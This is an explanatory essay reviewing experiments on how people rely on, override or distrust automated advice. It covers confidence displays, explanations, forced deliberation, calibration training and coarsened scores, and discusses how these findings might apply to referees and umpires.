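A court that cannot identify which judges are good at overriding automated advice could instead try to help all its judges do it better. Researchers have tested several ways of helping people use such advice, mostly on people paid to do short tasks online. Most change how often people follow the machine, but few make people clearly better at spotting its mistakes.

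### Showing the machine's confidence

If a program gives one answer a 95% chance of being right and another 55%, people have a reason to rely on it more for the first. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people do. They recruited 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers used census facts about each person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they chose whether to submit their own answer or the program's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

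Workers who did not see the program's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw it switched much more often when the program was over 80% confident. The researchers had hoped for this pattern, but it did not make the workers' final answers more accurate.

The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the program 75%, and the program was more accurate at every confidence level. Even when the program was only 55% confident, the workers' own guesses were less accurate on average. When it was 95% confident, they mostly agreed with it anyway. Low confidence justifies an override only if the person knows something that makes their own answer better. The researchers tried to give workers such knowledge by hiding marital status from the program in some conditions, but this lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

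*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the same task with 94 people. Participants who saw the program's confidence rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

People may also misread an accurate percentage. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that correcting a program's confidence scores to match its real accuracy was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with its predictions. Adjusting the scores again using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat risks, helped. In one standard version of the theory, people act on a 90% chance roughly as if it were 71%, so a display would have to show about 99% to make them act as if the chance were 90%. The adjustment did not change how much people said they trusted the program.

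*"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2022) reports a Stanford experiment in which people gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the program's answer and confidence level, and could then revise their own. They did better when the program exaggerated its confidence, because they had been giving its advice too little weight.

An exaggerated score pushes people towards the program's wrong answers, and anyone who checks it against results will find that it is false. An umpire who learned that "99%" really meant 90% would have good reason to distrust the next score.

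### Explaining the advice

An explanation could help people notice when a program has reasoned badly. The early experiments that seemed to show this used programs that were much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded participants to follow the program more would have helped them. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with a program and its explanations 75%, and the program alone 87%.

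In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed a fairer test, with 1,626 online workers and programs about as accurate as the workers. Some participants answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and others judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Some saw only the program's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer.

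On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the program alone 84%. People who saw the program's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the law-school questions, pairs also did better than either alone, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

In both tasks, explanations of the program's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by about five points even when the program was wrong. The researchers suspected that participants learned to discount the program's advice about books because its mistakes were so obvious.

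They also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the program was unsure. In each set of reviews, it was less confident in 25 cases, which included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but doubting it helped only if they could then work out the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants still liked explanations. When a person had written the highlights, 70% of those judging beer reviews found the program's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations had not made participants measurably more accurate, so such ratings are a poor reason for a company to pay for them.

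Later experiments have mostly found the same kind of benefit as in Lai and Tan's task. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, for example, highlighted words helped people accept more correct advice. This helps when people reject too much good advice, as those participants did, but it is a poor reason to add explanations for someone who already accepts nearly all advice.

### Making people decide first, wait or ask

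People may not read explanations carefully enough to benefit from them, so Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting advice. In their experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated program gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

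Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The researchers call these three methods cognitive forcing. The table gives results for picking the right ingredient. The figures for when the program was right are calculated from the other two accuracy rows, so they are approximate.

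| | No program | Advice shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the program was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the program was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the program when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but people working without the program still did much better on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants also followed less of the program's good advice.

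Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program is wrong. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the program was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. If *e* is the program's error rate, forcing helps when

$$0.19\,e > 0.05\,(1-e)$$

which means that the program must be wrong more than about 21% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a machine that was wrong only 4% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by about four points. They might react differently to such a machine, and the five-point loss is a rough figure, but a remedy that works with a poor adviser can clearly do harm with a good one.

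People disliked forcing less than many summaries of the study suggest. Asked if they would like to use the system often, participants gave it 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for immediate advice, and the difference was not significant. They did find it more complex. The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could mean that helpful friction annoys people, or that people inclined to trust a program both rate it highly and follow its wrong advice.

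The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people improved significantly when the program was wrong. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient to replace, so the gap may appear only on harder decisions.

In later work, Buçinca and Gajos let a learning algorithm choose what kind of help to give. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, people working with the program in many cases outperformed both people alone and the program alone. This makes sense if the best kind of help varies, because a fixed delay takes time even when the advice is plainly right.

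### Correcting people's view of their own accuracy

People can reject good advice because they underrate the machine or overrate themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared these causes in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the program's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the program was confident. The best arrangement let the program decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the program's predictions in those cases had almost no added benefit.

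Ma and colleagues tried to correct such overconfidence directly. They measured it by grouping a person's answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right, and 60% sure of each of another ten and gets six right, has an error of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0, or 0.10. In the 94-person study, people with larger errors both under-relied and over-relied more.

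The researchers then tested three corrections on 241 people working without a program. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, and a third first did a practice session that showed them the right answers and whether they had been too confident. Calibration improved in the group that questioned their answers and the group that practiced. Betting did not improve it, perhaps because the largest bet was worth only five cents. Questioning one's own answer was the most tiring method. People who got no correction had the worst calibration but were more satisfied than those in the two groups that improved.

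In the final experiment, 57 people did the practice session and 60 did not, and then all of them made predictions with a program's advice. Those who had practised rejected good advice less often and got more answers right, but they accepted bad advice about as often as the others.

Much of this gain may have come from learning the task. One group got 20 extra examples with answers in the practice session. Afterwards, those people were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, while the program was right 75% of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they did not choose significantly better than the other group.

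As a side effect, the training also made people more likely to follow whoever was more confident, themselves or the program. This went badly when the program was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. The program's confidence scores were accurate on average, but they were misleading in seven of the 20 cases the researchers had selected for this task. It was confident and wrong in one of them, and unsure and right in six.

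### Giving less detailed advice

If people handle percentages badly, a designer could hide the percentages. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Participants reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision to approve or reject. Some got no help, some saw a program's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

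Suppose a program gives a loan a 55% chance of being repaid. If refusing a loan that would be repaid is as bad as approving one that wouldn't, the officer should approve it, but an officer who gives the program too little weight might refuse. Now suppose the officer learns only that the chance is above 50%. Most loans in that group are much safer than this one, so the officer approves. The message is true, but it leaves out the exact figure that would have led to the mistake.

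With the threshold at 50%, the specialists were four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than colleagues who saw the full score. They were six points more accurate than those with no help, so the full score had improved accuracy by only about two points. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well, so simplifying the score was not enough by itself.

In this experiment, though, the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the program's information. The best policy was to follow the 50% signal, so the experiment could not show whether people with useful knowledge would still use that knowledge. The missing detail might matter to them. For example, a ball mark outside the line is a better reason to doubt a reading at the edge of the line than a reading 5 cm inside it, but an umpire who hears only "in" does not know which reading the system made.

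Men gained nearly four times as much from the program's help as women, although the two groups were equally accurate without it. Less experienced specialists gained more than veterans. Using their model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points, but a lender would need each employee's past decisions to set these thresholds.

### Seeing the machine make mistakes

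Practice with a machine can put people off relying on it, although it should also teach them when to do so. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it had made better forecasts than the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, which the researchers called *algorithm aversion*.

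Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it err, whereas Logg's judged the advice without seeing a record of mistakes. Logg's team also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. A person can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's, but still prefer their own judgment to the algorithm's and trust the algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake.

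Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, offer another way to reconcile the findings. They found that people with information an algorithm lacks tend to blend its forecast with their own without adjusting enough for which forecast is better informed. For example, suppose a shop manager always splits the difference between her forecast and a program's. The program predicts 100 sales, but she expects 200 because she knows about a street festival. She settles on 150, which is too low. The next day she has no special knowledge and guesses 140, the program again predicts 100, and she settles on 120, which is probably too high. She treats the program the same way on both days, but relies on it too much on the first and too little on the second.

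This fits the results of the other remedies. Showing such a manager more of the program's mistakes would make her give it less weight on both days. She needs to know which facts the program already uses, so that she can tell when a festival matters.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Keeping the adjustments small also limits the damage a bad override can do. This works for a sales forecast but not for a line call, which can only be in or out.

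### Being watched

Unlike most laboratory participants, officials decide in public. In an online experiment, David Almog, who also led the tennis study, tested how an audience affects reliance (Almog, 2025). He found that people disregarded useful advice because of how they might look to others, even when other people's opinions could not affect their pay, and that this made them less accurate.

In a follow-up closer to a real job, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with a program's recommendations. An evaluator's feedback affected their chance of a longer contract. Workers who knew the evaluator could see how much they relied on the program followed it less and did worse work.

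An employer could hide how often each worker follows the program, but it would then lose the record it needs to find out whose overrides are any good. It might be better to keep the record but judge workers only by their accuracy. Almog's results suggest that workers would have to believe they were being judged this way, since his workers cared about their image even when a bad one had no consequences for them.

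Following a program in front of others may make a worker look unskilled. But an audience might make football referees more likely to accept a video assistant's recommendation, because rejecting it in a full stadium may look stubborn. This could be one more reason why English referees so rarely keep their original decision.

### How far this applies to referees

The participants in these experiments were mainly online workers, with some loan specialists and other professionals. Sports already use versions of several remedies. Tennis line judges, baseball umpires and football referees make a first call before a machine or a colleague can correct them, and a goal-line watch gives a yes-or-no signal instead of a distance. But leagues did not introduce these arrangements as experiments on reliance, so their effect on officials' judgment is hard to isolate. The slow-motion experiments with referees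 varied the playback speed but did not test how referees use a machine's advice.

Experienced officials may benefit less, given the results from professionals. The veteran loan specialists gained less from advice than newer ones. In Logg's research, people who made forecasts for a living followed an algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it.

A very good machine might also make professionals careless. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which 181 recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality program made worse decisions than those with a poorer program or none. This is consistent with the research on people who monitor reliable automation. An employer could also let the better program decide alone, so the result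 does not imply that it should buy a worse one.

Time limits rule out some remedies. A compulsory 30-second wait would make the typical football monitor review half as long again, and a baseball player deciding whether to challenge has no time for one. Time pressure may also make referees more inclined to over-rely than online workers with no time limit. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Snyder and colleagues found that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly.

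The biggest difference is probably the error rate. Participants in the meal experiment saw a wrong suggestion on one question in four, while a good line-calling system might go a whole match without a noticeable mistake. With such a system, remedies that make people more sceptical would mostly cause them to reject correct calls. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and machines together do worse than the machine alone when the machine is the better judge should therefore concern tennis tournament organisers more than a company whose staff and software are about equally accurate.

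Football's subjective decisions are closer to Bansal's experiment, in which the two advisers were about equally good and made different mistakes. Showing people a second opinion and its confidence was enough for them to do better than either adviser. A league could try this by having its video assistants say how sure they are.
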